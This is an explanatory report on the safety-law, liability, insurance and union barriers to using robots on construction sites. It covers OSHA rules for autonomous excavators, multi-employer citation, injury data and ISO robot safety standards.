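# Regulatory, Liability and Union Barriers to Robots on Construction Sites

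## Construction sites, robots and the four kinds of barrier

Construction robots are computer-controlled machines that do all or part of a building task, such as digging, marking out floors, drilling, welding, finishing walls or photographing progress. A robot that does its task well may still be kept off a site, arrive late, cost extra or need a person assigned to it because of safety law, building codes, liability and insurance, or agreements between contractors and unions. These barriers are separate from technical readiness, which means whether a robot can do its task reliably on a real site. Their effect depends a good deal on how building firms organise a site, because several parties share the power to allow a robot onto it.

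### Who decides what comes on site

The owner, which may be a developer, a company or a public agency, pays for the project and hires a general contractor to run the whole job. The general contractor hires subcontractors for most of the work. Subcontractors usually specialise by trade. A trade, or craft, is a recognised kind of construction work, such as electrical work or ironwork, with its own training and often its own union. A large building can involve dozens of these firms, many working in the same rooms in the same week. The building official, a local authority, issues permits, inspects the work and approves the building for use. Insurers cover the owner and the contractors against claims for injury and damage.

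An ordinary excavator or drilling robot generally needs no government license before it enters a US construction site. The firm that does the work has the first say over equipment, because standard US construction contracts leave the contractor in charge of "means and methods". In practice, a subcontractor with a robot still needs the general contractor's consent, because the general contractor controls access, the schedule and safety across the site. The owner can require or ban robots in the contract. The building official judges the work and has little say over the equipment used. An insurer cannot order a machine off the site, but it can decline to cover it, and few contractors would run a machine without coverage. Where a union agreement applies, the union may have a claim over who operates the machine.

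In recent cases the contractor has usually moved first. Thibault (2026), in *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*, reported that MasTec, a large energy contractor, will use robotic attachments from the startup Gritt on its renewable energy sites. The British contractor Tilbury Douglas put an off-the-shelf humanoid robot on one of its sites in 2026. Its technical director, Mark Buckle, told the trade magazine Construction Management, in *‘With any AI you need human oversight’*, that he settles the risk assessments with the firm's own safety team, as specific legislation is some way off. Owners sometimes take the lead too. JTC, Singapore's state industrial developer, has agreed with the Japanese contractor Obayashi to use JTC's projects to work out what a "robot-ready" site would need.

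Daniel Ahmoye, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told the trade publication Construction Dive in August 2026 that adopters will be either firms that specialise fully in one trade or integrated contractors that own the entire chain from engineering to construction. He was discussing who will invest in the technology, but the division of work on a site among separate companies also gives integrated contractors an advantage. They can plan the robot's work, clear its path and arrange its insurance within one company, while a mid-sized general contractor has to negotiate each of these with others.

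### Three ways of running a robot

For legal purposes, a robot's shape matters less than where people are while it works. The operator of a remote-controlled demolition machine, for instance, may stand several metres away and steer every movement with a handset. This arrangement is legally familiar, because the operator can be trained, licensed, blamed and represented by a union, just like one in a cab.

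Other robots carry out the task themselves while a person stays nearby to set them up, watch them and stop them. Most small machines now in use are of this attended type. Construction Dive mentions a Dusty Robotics machine that marks wall layouts on the floor and a Canvas machine that helps with drywall, the plasterboard lining of interior walls. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Robots expanding limits of mega projects*, report that 37 types of robot work alongside people at Terminal 3 of Shanghai Pudong airport. A photograph with the report shows a worker operating one of the welding robots.

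The third way is to run the machine with no person at the controls, on site or elsewhere. On excavators from Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company that former Waymo engineers helped found, a site manager still sets the initial plan, but the software then senses the ground, plans the motion and digs. The machine checks its own progress and will "call home" if it gets stuck, according to the company's technology chief, Kevin Peterson, quoted in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026). Because nobody controls the machine from minute to minute, it is no longer clear who is bound by a rule that gives duties to "the operator".

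The same machine can switch between these modes. Bedrock's excavators dug under human supervision for a year before the operators left the cabs. The Tilbury Douglas humanoid walks autonomously in a test area in Birmingham, but everywhere else a handler accompanies it with an emergency stop button. The legal question therefore depends on how a robot is being used on a particular day, and a contractor who has cleared a robot for attended use has not necessarily cleared it to run alone.

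Much of the economic case for construction robots depends on the supervision ratio, the number of robots that one person oversees, or may oversee under a rule or contract. A robot that needs its own attendant can still improve accuracy or reduce back strain, but it cannot do much about a shortage of workers.

### What robots were doing on sites in late 2026

Bedrock provides the clearest case of unattended work. On August 17, 2026, the company announced that its excavators were digging on customers' projects with nobody in the cab. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) names Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction among the customers. Sundt is using the machines at a water treatment plant in Nevada, Zachry on 1.2 million cubic yards of civil sitework, and a third firm, Champion Site Prep, on a multi-million cubic yard earthworks site in Texas.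 *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (Move the Needle, 2026) dates the first paid autonomous digging to mid-August. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors put in $600 million in October at a valuation of $4.1 billion, up from $1.75 billion in February.

The cubic yards measure the size of the projects, and Oitzman does not say how many machines there are or how much earth they have moved unattended. The machines do the early, rough work of clearing, cut and fill (taking earth from high ground to raise low ground) and preparing for foundations. Peterson said that finer work is still to come, as are clusters of excavators, bulldozers and trucks working together. However, the machines already have to react to water trucks that drive up to them, which makes the August deployments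 a real test of running such equipment around people.

The choice of site has helped. Eric Cylwik, Sundt's director of innovation, told the trade magazine ENR that the digging was much the same task twelve hours a day, seven days a week. ENR also noted that autonomous equipment is now usually tested on large, remote sites, where skilled operators are scarce and expensive, and that the contractor Bechtel had used excavators from another company, Built Robotics, to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas. A remote solar farm probably also has fewer trades sharing the ground, fewer neighbours and fewer inspections interrupting the work than a city tower. If so, robots have started where the barriers are lowest and the task is easiest, and their success there is weak evidence that they would succeed on a hospital project in a large city.

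Robots that only observe the work are also spreading. Stanton (2026), in *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*, reported that the British contractor McLaren would use four-legged robots running software from FieldAI. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* describes that software as able to work without a prior map, GPS or a link to the cloud. A robot that photographs the work adds nothing to the building that an inspector would have to approve or a later buyer could sue over, so it faces fewer of the barriers than one that builds.

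Whether humanoids have done paid site work depends on what counts as work. Tilbury Douglas (2026) announced in April that it was the first major contractor to deploy a humanoid on a live site. The robot, a Unitree G1 about 130 centimetres tall, captures 360-degree images and progress reports, and the company expected it to save 40 hours a month. It took over walk-arounds on which site engineers had spent one to two hours a day, according to *The Industry That Needs Humanoid Robots Most Is the Hardest One* in the industry newsletter Bricks & Bytes Bulletin. In Japan, the contractor Shimizu sent a humanoid with a camera round the site of what will be the country's tallest building. The robot followed a set route at one metre per second, Quirke (2026) reported in July in *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*. Shimizu hopes its robots will learn painting from human workers.

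Yet *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that no humanoid is in operation in the field. Given the British and Japanese trials, that is true only if "operation" means doing a trade's work. The paper's own Unitree humanoid learned eight actions from watching workers, including carrying a pipe and lifting boxes, and performed them in a laboratory. Its joints were on average about 8 centimetres out of position, which may be accurate enough for carrying a box but would not be for fixing a bracket. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* mentions a Japanese humanoid that can install drywall by itself but has had little testing. On the published evidence, humanoids have done useful inspection rounds in contractors' own trials, but no client has yet paid for one to do trade work. The reasons so far are mostly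 technical: balance, tool handling and batteries that last about two hours.

### The four barriers and a test for them

Safety rules are the first barrier to using a robot on a construction site. In the United States, they come mainly from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, and from states that run their own programs. They govern how close people may be to moving equipment and, in some cases, who must be at the controls.

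Building codes set requirements for the finished structure, licensing laws reserve some tasks, such as electrical work, for qualified people, and inspectors check the work at fixed stages. Liability law determines who pays for an injury or a defect. Insurers price that risk in advance, and the insurance contract determines whether the liable party is covered. Union agreements set out which workers do which tasks and on what terms, and they may affect the use of robots even if the people who signed them never considered robots.

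Only some of these barriers are public law. A contractor can offer an insurer a higher premium or a union better terms and may reach a deal within weeks, but it cannot buy an exemption from a safety standard.

One can separate the effects of these barriers from the current technical limits of any robot by asking what would still stop it, delay it, add cost or require a person if it worked perfectly.

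Even if a drywall robot works perfectly, inspections, insurance and union agreements can reduce the savings from using it without forbidding it. Before the boards go up, an inspector normally has to see the wiring and pipes that they will cover. This is a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until an inspector has approved it, and it delays the robot just as it would a human crew. The faster the robot works, the larger the share of the schedule spent waiting. An insurer with no record of losses for such machines may charge more at first. A union agreement may give the work to carpenters and so place a carpenter beside the robot. The robot's purchase price and short battery life may well decide whether anyone buys it, but they don't result from any rule.

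The test is harder to apply when a robot works perfectly but no one can show that it does. Regulators, insurers and site safety managers rely on evidence, so they may restrict a flawless machine with no track record as much as a mediocre one. The resulting delay counts as a barrier because the machine is ready and people are waiting for proof.

By this test, only some of the Tilbury Douglas humanoid's limits are technical. Better batteries and steadier legs would remove two of them. The robot has a handler partly because it weighs about 35 kilograms and could walk through a pane of glass. Better balance might remove that need too, though a cautious safety team could keep the handler until the robot had a track record. The insurance would remain unsettled however well the robot walked. Bedrock also keeps a person in the loop, which it says is to make sure the work succeeds and to keep interruptions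 short. This is the company's operating choice, not a legal requirement.

### Why adoption surveys do not answer the question

Researchers and trade bodies have often asked contractors what holds robots back. For *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots*, Emaminejad and Akhavian (2023) interviewed 11 people from five US construction companies between May and August 2022. They showed each person a video of robots at work and asked what limits adoption. The interviewees named the cost of the machines, the lack of a clear business case, unfamiliarity with the technology, the disorder of a changing site, the lack of standard designs and interfaces, closed-mindedness and workers' fear of losing their jobs.

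If the robot were perfect, most of the items on that list would disappear or become a question of price. Disorder on site is a technical problem. Fear of job loss can be a barrier in the sense used here only when it takes a form that binds the contractor, such as a clause in an agreement, a grievance or a refusal to work. An interviewee's mention of fear doesn't show whether any of those exists.

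Surveys of robot use also don't show which rules the users had to satisfy or what kept other firms out. BuiltWorlds, a Chicago research firm, found a sharp rise in use in 2026, but accounts of its size differ. Construction Dive put the growth in contractors using robots at 45 percent, with the group that had only run pilots nearly tripling, while the trade magazine Contractor (2026) reported in its headline that adoption had more than doubled. Both could be right if the larger figure counts firms that had only run a pilot.

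Answers also depend on who is interviewed. Some of the people Emaminejad and Akhavian interviewed had never seen a robot in use on a site. Someone without that experience thinks of cost and reliability, which come up before a purchase, rather than insurance exclusions, an inspector's doubts or a dispute over which union runs the machine, which come up after it. Tilbury Douglas was still working through liability with its insurers when its humanoid had been on site for ten weeks, and Buckle's team was finding a new risk to document most days.

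## Workplace safety law and who must be at the controls

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives duties to employers, so it applies to a robot only through the firms that run it or have people working near it. OSHA issues standards for particular hazards, and the Act's General Duty Clause covers serious hazards that no standard addresses. OSHA has no standards specific to robotics, according to the agency's guide *Robotics*. The older rules that the guide lists as relevant, such as those on machine guards and on cutting the power before maintenance, all come from the code for factories and other general industry. Construction has its own code, 29 CFR Part 1926, and much of it is written for machines with drivers.

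A contractor using an autonomous machine therefore has to work out how rules about drivers apply to a machine that has no driver, and judge for itself what the general duty requires.

### The General Duty Clause

The general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Congress meant it as a catchall because OSHA could never write a standard for every kind of work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2003) said it must prove that the employer failed to remove a hazard to which its own employees were exposed, that the hazard was recognised and likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

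Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors may cite a hazard only if they can document that employees were exposed to it, normally within the previous six months. A robotic excavator working inside a fence that nobody enters exposes no one, so keeping people out is a contractor's simplest way to comply, at least on sites with room for a fence.

OSHA can prove that a hazard is recognised by showing that either the employer or its industry knew of it. *Construction Safety Report Looks at Hazard Prevention for Human-Robot Interactions* (2022) reported that researchers at CPWR, a construction safety research centre, had identified 40 hazards from robots and automation on sites and sorted them into seven groups. In October 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace safety, issued a bulletin on construction robots. It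 warned of workers being struck or crushed, unexpected movement, dropped loads, sensor faults, software changes and limits in obstacle detection, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Highlights Emerging Safety Risks of Construction Robotics* (2026). These publications are meant to help firms use robots safely, but they also give OSHA growing evidence of what the industry knows. A contractor would now struggle to argue that nobody in the industry knew a robot might fail to detect a person.

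An excavator bucket easily meets the clause's requirement of serious harm, but a small robot that marks wall lines on a floor probably doesn't. The clause therefore has little effect on many of the machines now in use.

A 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., shows what can count as a feasible fix. Rath and Idzik (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Ruled on Exposing Employer Defenses in Multi-Employer Worksite Case*, describe an accident at a well where several contractors were working. One contractor, Jaguar, opened a valve without closing another. The pressure burst a corroded pipe, which flailed and killed or severely injured three workers. OSHA cited a different contractor, TCP Specialists, under the General Duty Clause. TCP argued that it had not created the hazard, did not control the valves and had reported the rising pressure. It also argued that a buffer zone would not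 have helped, because the workers near the wellhead were doing essential tasks.

The court upheld the citation, reasoning that TCP controlled where its own employees stood and that the expert who testified about their presence near the well was credible. A buffer zone is an obvious remedy for a robot too, so after this ruling an employer whose crew works beside someone else's autonomous excavator can't avoid a citation by blaming the excavator's owner. TCP's argument about essential tasks might be stronger if a worker had to stand near the machine, to check the depth of a trench for example. OSHA would then need to propose another fix, such as a machine that stops when anyone comes within reach.

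Proving every element of a General Duty Clause violation takes work, and OSHA doesn't often use the clause. In Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*, OSHA spokesperson Kimberly Tucker called it a misconception that the agency can cite any condition an inspector believes is unsafe. In fiscal 2010, OSHA cited far fewer violations of the clause than of its scaffolding standard, which had more than 9,000.

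OSHA has also proposed narrowing the clause to exclude hazards inherent in certain professional activities. The proposal draws on a case against SeaWorld over a trainer killed by a killer whale. Jenner & Block's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* argues that OSHA's reasoning extends to any occupation with inherent risks. OSHA will take testimony on the change at public hearings, according to Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026). Even a broad exclusion would probably do little for robot users. A contractor would have to show that earth cannot be moved without exposing people to the machine, but makers of autonomous excavators promise that their machines can move it without that exposure.

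### Construction rules that assume a driver

None of the main construction rules forbids operating an excavator with nobody in the cab. Several require a competent or qualified person elsewhere, and the crane rules come close to requiring someone at the controls.

The broadest operator rule, 29 CFR 1926.20(b)(4), allows only employees "qualified by training or experience" to operate equipment and machinery. OSHA confirmed in reply to a 2015 letter that the rule covers heavy-truck drivers on construction sites. The rule limits who may operate a machine but doesn't require that anybody operate it, so it permits an empty cab. It is less clear whether a site manager who sets an excavator's digging plan, or a remote supervisor who can stop it, counts as operating it. A careful contractor will assume that both do and keep training records for them. This takes little effort because the rule doesn't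 require a license or exam, or specify where the operator must be.

The same section requires "frequent and regular inspections" of sites, materials and equipment by competent persons. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *OSHA Standards With Special Requirements* (2026) defines a competent person as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. This rule does require a person, but not necessarily in the cab. A walking robot can photograph the site, but a person still has to judge the photographs and be able to stop the work.

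Cranes face the strictest rules. OSHA's 29 CFR 1926.1427 requires employers to ensure that each operator is trained, certified and evaluated, and that a trainer continuously monitors any trainee on site. Rule 1926.1417 bars the operator from leaving the controls while a load is suspended, except under narrow conditions, and from doing anything that diverts attention from the lift. Remote control by a certified operator seems compatible with these rules, since the controls need not be in a cab. A crane that lifts with nobody at any controls would be very hard to reconcile with them. The ban on distraction probably also prevents one operator from running several cranes at once. The crane rules exclude excavators, even when they lift pipe with a sling, which is partly why digging was legally easier to automate than lifting.

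The vehicle and earthmoving rules mostly concern equipment. On-site vehicles need working brakes and a horn "at the operator's station", according to a summary by J. J. Keller, a safety compliance publisher. Earthmoving machines with a blocked rear view may reverse only with an audible alarm or a signal from an employee. A converted excavator or truck keeps its cab, horn and alarm, so it can easily meet these rules. A purpose-built truck with no cab has no operator's station, and OSHA would have to decide whether a horn elsewhere on the machine is good enough. OSHA can treat a departure from the rules as too minor to cite if it has no direct bearing on safety. J. J. Keller's *Heavy Equipment Regulations Overview* also describes a rule that requires lights, reflectors or lit barricades to mark equipment left unattended at night near active work. It is unclear whether a robot digging at midnight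 counts as "left unattended", but lights would satisfy the rule if it does.

Lighting rules are also written for human eyes. Areas where work is in progress must have natural or artificial light, even if only a robot that senses its surroundings with lasers is working there. OSHA has proposed changing the construction lighting rules, among others.

29 CFR 1926.651 requires a competent person to inspect the ground and any protective supports at an excavation every day before work starts, as needed during the shift, and after rain or anything else that makes a collapse more likely. These inspections are compulsory only when the employer can reasonably expect employees to be exposed to the hazard. If a robot is cutting a slope on an empty site, daily inspections may not be required, but once pipelayers are due to enter a trench it has dug, a competent person must be there to inspect it.

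### State plans, variances and penalties

Some states enforce workplace safety rules themselves under plans approved by federal OSHA. There are 29 such plans, and their standards must be at least as effective as the federal ones and may be stricter. Seven cover only state and local government workers, and the other 22 apply to private contractors. Bedrock's 2026 projects have put unattended excavators under both systems, in Nevada, which runs one of the 22 plans, and in Texas, which is under federal enforcement. A state can also require a driver, as California did for farm tractors.

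An employer that cannot or does not want to follow a standard may apply for a variance. For a permanent variance, the employer must describe its alternative, tell its employees about the application, and prove that the alternative is as safe as the standard. OSHA publishes the application, takes comments and may hold a hearing. The agency has granted variances to tunnelling contractors whose modern boring machines required work at air pressures above the limit in its old rules, which suggests that variances can work for new machinery. However, OSHA grants them employer by employer, and under the Field Operations Manual inspectors can cite a contractor that departs from the standard before its variance is granted. A contractor might need a variance to use an autonomous crane, but for autonomous excavators there is mostly no standard to seek a variance from. No variance can relieve an employer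 of the general duty.

The fines are small for the industry. The maximum is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one (Gilmore, *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, 2026). An employer that fails to correct a violation may owe up to $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days. The amounts did not rise with inflation in 2026 because the law ties the increase to the October consumer price index, and a government shutdown prevented that month's figure from being calculated. Firms with up to 25 employees can get a 70 percent reduction, which would lower the maximum for a serious violation to about $5,000. State amounts differ, and Washington adjusted its 2026 penalties for a 2.92 percent rise in consumer prices (Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, *Base and Maximum Penalty Rates*, 2026).

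*OSHA Cites Pipeline Contractor After Fatal Drilling Incident* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that OSHA proposed penalties of $165,514 against a contractor after a rotating pipe stem killed a worker in Florida. A penalty of that size will not change the plans of a company that has raised $600 million. An employer can also face federal criminal charges if it willfully violates a standard and an employee dies as a result. Violating the General Duty Clause alone is not a federal crime, so the lack of a robot standard also reduces the threat of prosecution. Contractors probably worry more about the stoppage after a death, the effect on later bids and the civil claims.

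### Who may be cited when an excavator hits someone

OSHA can cite more than one employer on a site for the same hazard. Under its *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), inspectors identify each firm's role and then decide whether it did enough to meet that role's duties. A creating employer caused the hazard. An exposing employer has its own workers near it. A correcting employer is responsible for fixing it, such as a carpentry firm hired to maintain guardrails. A controlling employer, usually the general contractor, has general authority over the site. One firm can have several roles. OSHA can cite only exposing employers under the General Duty Clause, a limit that matters a great deal for robots.

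Suppose an earthwork subcontractor runs an autonomous excavator on a large site. The cab is empty, and a technician employed by the robot company watches several machines from another city. An electrician walks across the site to check a conduit. The sensors fail to detect her, and the excavator's swinging bucket hits and kills her.

The inspector first looks for a standard that fits the accident. If the machine had been reversing with a broken alarm, the earthmoving rule would apply, and OSHA could consider every firm in any of the roles. The earthwork firm would be the creating employer and the general contractor the controlling employer. OSHA would ask whether the general contractor took reasonable care to find and stop violations. In one of the policy's examples, OSHA would cite a general contractor that repeatedly pointed out a painter's fall-protection violations but did nothing more,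 because it had no escalating system to make the painter comply. A general contractor that saw the robot reversing without an alarm and only complained would be in the same position.

Because the machine was swinging rather than reversing, though, OSHA would probably have to rely on the General Duty Clause. The electrician's employer would then be the most exposed firm. Under the TCP ruling, it could not defend itself by saying that someone else owned the excavator. It would have to show that it had asked for the hazard to be fixed, warned its crew and taken reasonable steps of its own, such as changing the walking route. 29 CFR 1926.21 also requires it to have taught its employees to recognise and avoid unsafe conditions. If nobody had told the crew how the excavator behaves, that would be good evidence that the employer had not met this requirement.

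If one of the earthwork firm's employees was checking levels near the bucket, the firm is an exposing employer too, and OSHA can cite it under the General Duty Clause. It is not an exposing employer if it had taken all its staff off the site. The same test applies to the general contractor, whose supervisors usually walk the site and so may be exposed. The firm that automates most completely can therefore avoid citation under the clause, even though a firm whose electrician walked past the machine can still be cited. This gives neighbouring trades a good reason to demand a fence or a schedule that keeps them apart from the machine before they agree to work near it.

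The Act covers the robot company as the employer of its technician, who was hundreds of miles away and in no danger. It does not regulate the company as the machine's manufacturer, so the company's responsibility is mostly a matter for civil claims.

OSHA must also prove that a cited employer knew of the hazard or could have known with reasonable diligence. Douglas Parker, who led OSHA from 2021 to 2025, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that with AI equipment this judgment will depend on what data the system collects and how the employer uses them. *Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker* (Parker, 2026) does not discuss excavators, but the point applies directly to them. An autonomous machine may record every time it stops for a pedestrian. A log with no near misses would help the employer's defence, but if it shows twenty on the electricians' route in the week before the death,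 an employer with access to it will find it hard to claim it did not know of the hazard.

A recent accident with an ordinary machine led to proposed penalties for more than one firm. A worker clearing dirt under a Texas elementary school died when he was trapped between a mini-excavator and a concrete beam. OSHA cited the contractor, D L Bandy Constructors, for one willful violation (removing the machines' rollover protection) and 15 serious ones. A staffing agency that supplied temporary workers for the project received two serious citations. The proposed penalties totaled more than $299,000, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Texas Firms Face Fines After Fatal Crawl Space Accident* (2026). Courts have continued to accept such citations. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Southeast upheld citations against a roofing contractor that had argued it did not directly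 control a subcontractor's workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eleventh Circuit Keeps Multi-Employer OSHA Roofing Citation* (2026).

### What the injury data show

US data cannot yet show whether robots make construction safer. Injury records have no standard code for robots and seldom describe how a robot accident happened, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. NIOSH and some states investigate individual cases, which can show why a particular worker was hurt but not how often such accidents happen. NIOSH research identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, a figure that Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* repeats. Without a standard code, the total depends on how researchers search the records and what they count as a robot. It covers all industries, and it cannot be converted to a rate because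 nobody knows how many hours of robot work were done in that period.

The evidence from construction consists of a few cases and some models. Breloff, Earnest and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Construction*, report that a demolition robot seriously injured two workers by pinning them against a solid structure. Remote control from nearby can be dangerous, even though it may be legally familiar. NIOSH is now using a virtual demolition robot to study why operators step within its reach and how they react when it moves unexpectedly.

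Breloff and colleagues also describe a computer model of a robot either pushing a worker or hitting the worker's back and bending the body at the waist. Researchers can vary the robot's speed and the worker's height and weight to estimate how fast the robot can move without injuring someone it hits. These estimates can help set a speed limit, but the model cannot be used to predict how often collisions will happen.

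Automation could in principle prevent many deaths. The federal census of fatal injuries recorded 1,075 deaths in US construction in 2023, about two in five of them from falls, slips and trips. A robot prevents a fall only if it does the job at height and nobody has to go up to load, fix or inspect it. An autonomous excavator protects its former driver from a rollover, but it can still hit people on foot, and there is one fewer person to notice them. Better sensors may protect them whether a person or a computer is driving. Parker credited proximity detection with making mines safer, so a fair test of autonomy would compare an autonomous excavator with a human-driven one that carries the same sensors.

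That test would need a lot of data. Construction had about 9.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2023. To show with 95 percent confidence that robots do better, a fleet would need roughly 31,000 full-time years of work without a death. A thousand excavators running twelve hours a day, seven days a week, would take about 14 years to reach that total. Firms could show that their machines are safe sooner by using non-fatal injuries, which are much more common, but the missing injury code is a practical obstacle.

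Several bodies have endorsed automation before having such evidence. The Texas Department of Insurance's *From hard hats to high-tech* describes autonomous bulldozers and excavators under the heading "Driverless machines make risky sites safer", and adds that employers must update safety procedures and train workers. Kleiner (2026), in *Hazard prevention isn’t enough. Construction must automate and eliminate danger*, calls some safety systems so risky that they are bound to fail. Removing people from danger is a sound safety principle, but it supports using a particular robot only if people leave the area.

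### Does the lack of a robot rule help or hinder?

Officials have paid more attention to robots in 2026, but mostly by requesting information. In November, NIOSH asked for public comment on humanoid robots at work, with eight questions on matters such as which hazards deserve the most attention and how to test safety under realistic conditions. Comments are open until February 22, 2027, and the notice proposes no rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). NIOSH does research and cannot issue binding standards.

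A House subcommittee held hearings on workplace technology in February and May. In February, Representative Glenn Grothman asked how anyone can validate AI safety tools and warned employers against delegating responsibility to them, according to Safety+Health's *House subcommittee hearing explores AI and worker safety*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Must Support Worker Safety, Trades Industry Officials Testify* (2026) reported that the head of the Mason Contractors Association of America said at the same hearing that AI should not be used to replace workers. By May, Republicans on the subcommittee were pressing for a flexible, industry-led approach, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Adds New Element to the Work-Safety Debate on Capitol Hill* (2026).

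Local governments may act sooner. San Mateo County in California has advanced a measure that would require covered businesses to choose among three remedies for workers displaced by autonomous robots, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026). Such a rule would add to the cost of a robot regardless of how safe the robot is.

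Contractors can read the lack of a federal robot standard as permission to use robots. They need no test certificate or government approval of the software, and they can change the machine without asking OSHA. A detailed standard written now might well describe current technology and stay in force for decades. The best evidence for this view is that the excavators that began paid work in August 2026 did so without any new rule.

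A cautious firm may see the same gap as a risk. An employer can look up in a standard what is enough, but under the General Duty Clause it learns whether its fence was far enough away only after somebody has been hurt. Parker also testified that some OSHA standards are too outdated to permit certain AI technologies in industrial processes, though he did not name any. A general contractor that cannot tell whether its robot falls under such a rule may keep an attendant beside the machine or put off using it.

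So far the permissive reading is stronger for earthmoving. The rules do not require an operator in the excavator cab, and workers can be kept away from the machine on a big site. Fines are modest, and an inspection before an accident is unlikely. Parker (2026), in *Written Testimony of the Hon. Douglas L. Parker*, said that OSHA had well below 700 federal inspectors, the fewest in its history, and that the president's 2027 budget would cut inspections by 36 percent from their 2025 level. The general duty is harder to satisfy inside a crowded building, because people from other trades cannot stay out of the robot's way all day. Contractors there will probably need an attendant, a slower machine or night work, each of which reduces the saving.

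The same budget proposal would cut NIOSH by 75 percent and end all its current safety research. OSHA would keep its legal powers over robots, but contractors would lose a main public source of evidence on how close people can safely work to a robot.

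## Safe distances and the certification of robots

Under the General Duty Clause, a US contractor has to protect people from a moving robot, but no OSHA rule sets a safe distance. Engineers work it out from technical standards, mostly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards are voluntary in the United States. OSHA lists several as guidance, noting that they are not OSHA regulations. Its list still has the 2012 American version of the main robot standard, which ISO has since revised. A contractor still has good reason to follow the standards, because it can then show an inspector, an insurer or a jury that it did.

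### Risk assessment and reliability

The maker of a robot begins with a risk assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the machinery law that applies from January 2027, sets out the usual steps. The maker defines what the machine is for and how people can be expected to misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates each risk from how severe the injury could be and how likely it is. If a risk is too high, the maker must reduce it in a fixed order: design the hazard out if possible, then add guards or protective devices, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective equipment.

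The maker of a robot that drills holes in ceilings might choose a lighter arm so that a collision does less harm, fit a laser scanner that stops the robot when someone comes close, and tell users to wear eye protection. Foreseeable misuse would include an electrician ducking under the arm because the robot is blocking the shortest way to the stairs. In a factory, the firm that installs a robot can usually assess these risks once, because the walls and walking routes stay the same. On a building site, the way to the stairs may change within days, so somebody has to check whether the assessment still holds.

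The scanner, the controller that reads it and the brakes together perform a safety function. Its reliability is usually graded under another standard, ISO 13849, from performance level a (lowest) to e. The grade is based on the chance per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. Level b allows 3 to 10 such failures per million hours. Level d, the traditional requirement for industrial robots, allows 0.1 to 1. If 1,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, level d would permit up to two dangerous failures a year across the fleet, and level b up to 20. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault.

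Performance levels mainly concern faults such as a broken wire or a stuck relay. A scanner with no faults can still miss a worker crouching behind a pallet, and its performance level doesn't show how often that happens. Factories can keep the floor clear and the lighting constant, but a construction site has dust, rain and stacks of material. For a robot that detects people with a neural network, the rate at which it misses them is probably more important than its performance level.

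### Which standards fit a construction site

ISO 10218 is the main standard for robot arms. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation, with its tools, workpieces and surroundings. The 2011 edition set the same requirements for a small arm as for one that lifts car bodies. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, explains that the 2025 edition divides arms into two classes. Arms too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only performance level b, while all others keep the stricter requirements. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a maximum-force test for the weaker class among the changes. The new edition also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. An arm that can hold a drill against concrete or lift plasterboard is unlikely to count as weak, so construction robots will have to meet most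 of the new requirements and will benefit little from the looser ones for weak arms.

ISO/TS 15066 dealt with collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence, and ISO has now moved its content into Part 2 of ISO 10218. There are three main methods for keeping people safe around these robots. A person can guide the arm by hand. The robot can limit its power and force so that it can't hit someone hard enough to injure them. Or it can monitor speed and separation, slowing or stopping before anyone is close enough to be hit.

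For the force method, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each part of the body. A hand trapped against a surface should bear no more than 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. A robot arm without a tool can stay below that, but a drill bit or the edge of a steel stud concentrates the force on a small area of skin. For many building tasks, the contractor therefore has to rely on keeping workers at a safe distance.

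Neither document fits a construction site well. Part 2 excludes places where the public has access (ISO, 2025), which is no obstacle on a fenced site. The physical assumptions cause more trouble, because a safety feature that works indoors can stop work outdoors. In Engineering News-Record's *What 5,000 Autonomous Hours in Heavy Industry Taught Us*, Rishabh Aggarwal, who runs Raise Robotics, describes a collaborative arm marking out a façade on the eighth floor of an Austin, Texas, building. At about −5 °C the arm kept stopping although nothing was touching it, because the cold had stiffened the lubricant in its joints and its force sensors could not distinguish the extra resistance from a collision. Part of the arm was extended near the slab edge, and engineers needed two to three hours to recover the robot. The problem was technical, and Raise fixed it by replacing that arm across its fleet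 with one rated for a wider range of temperatures.

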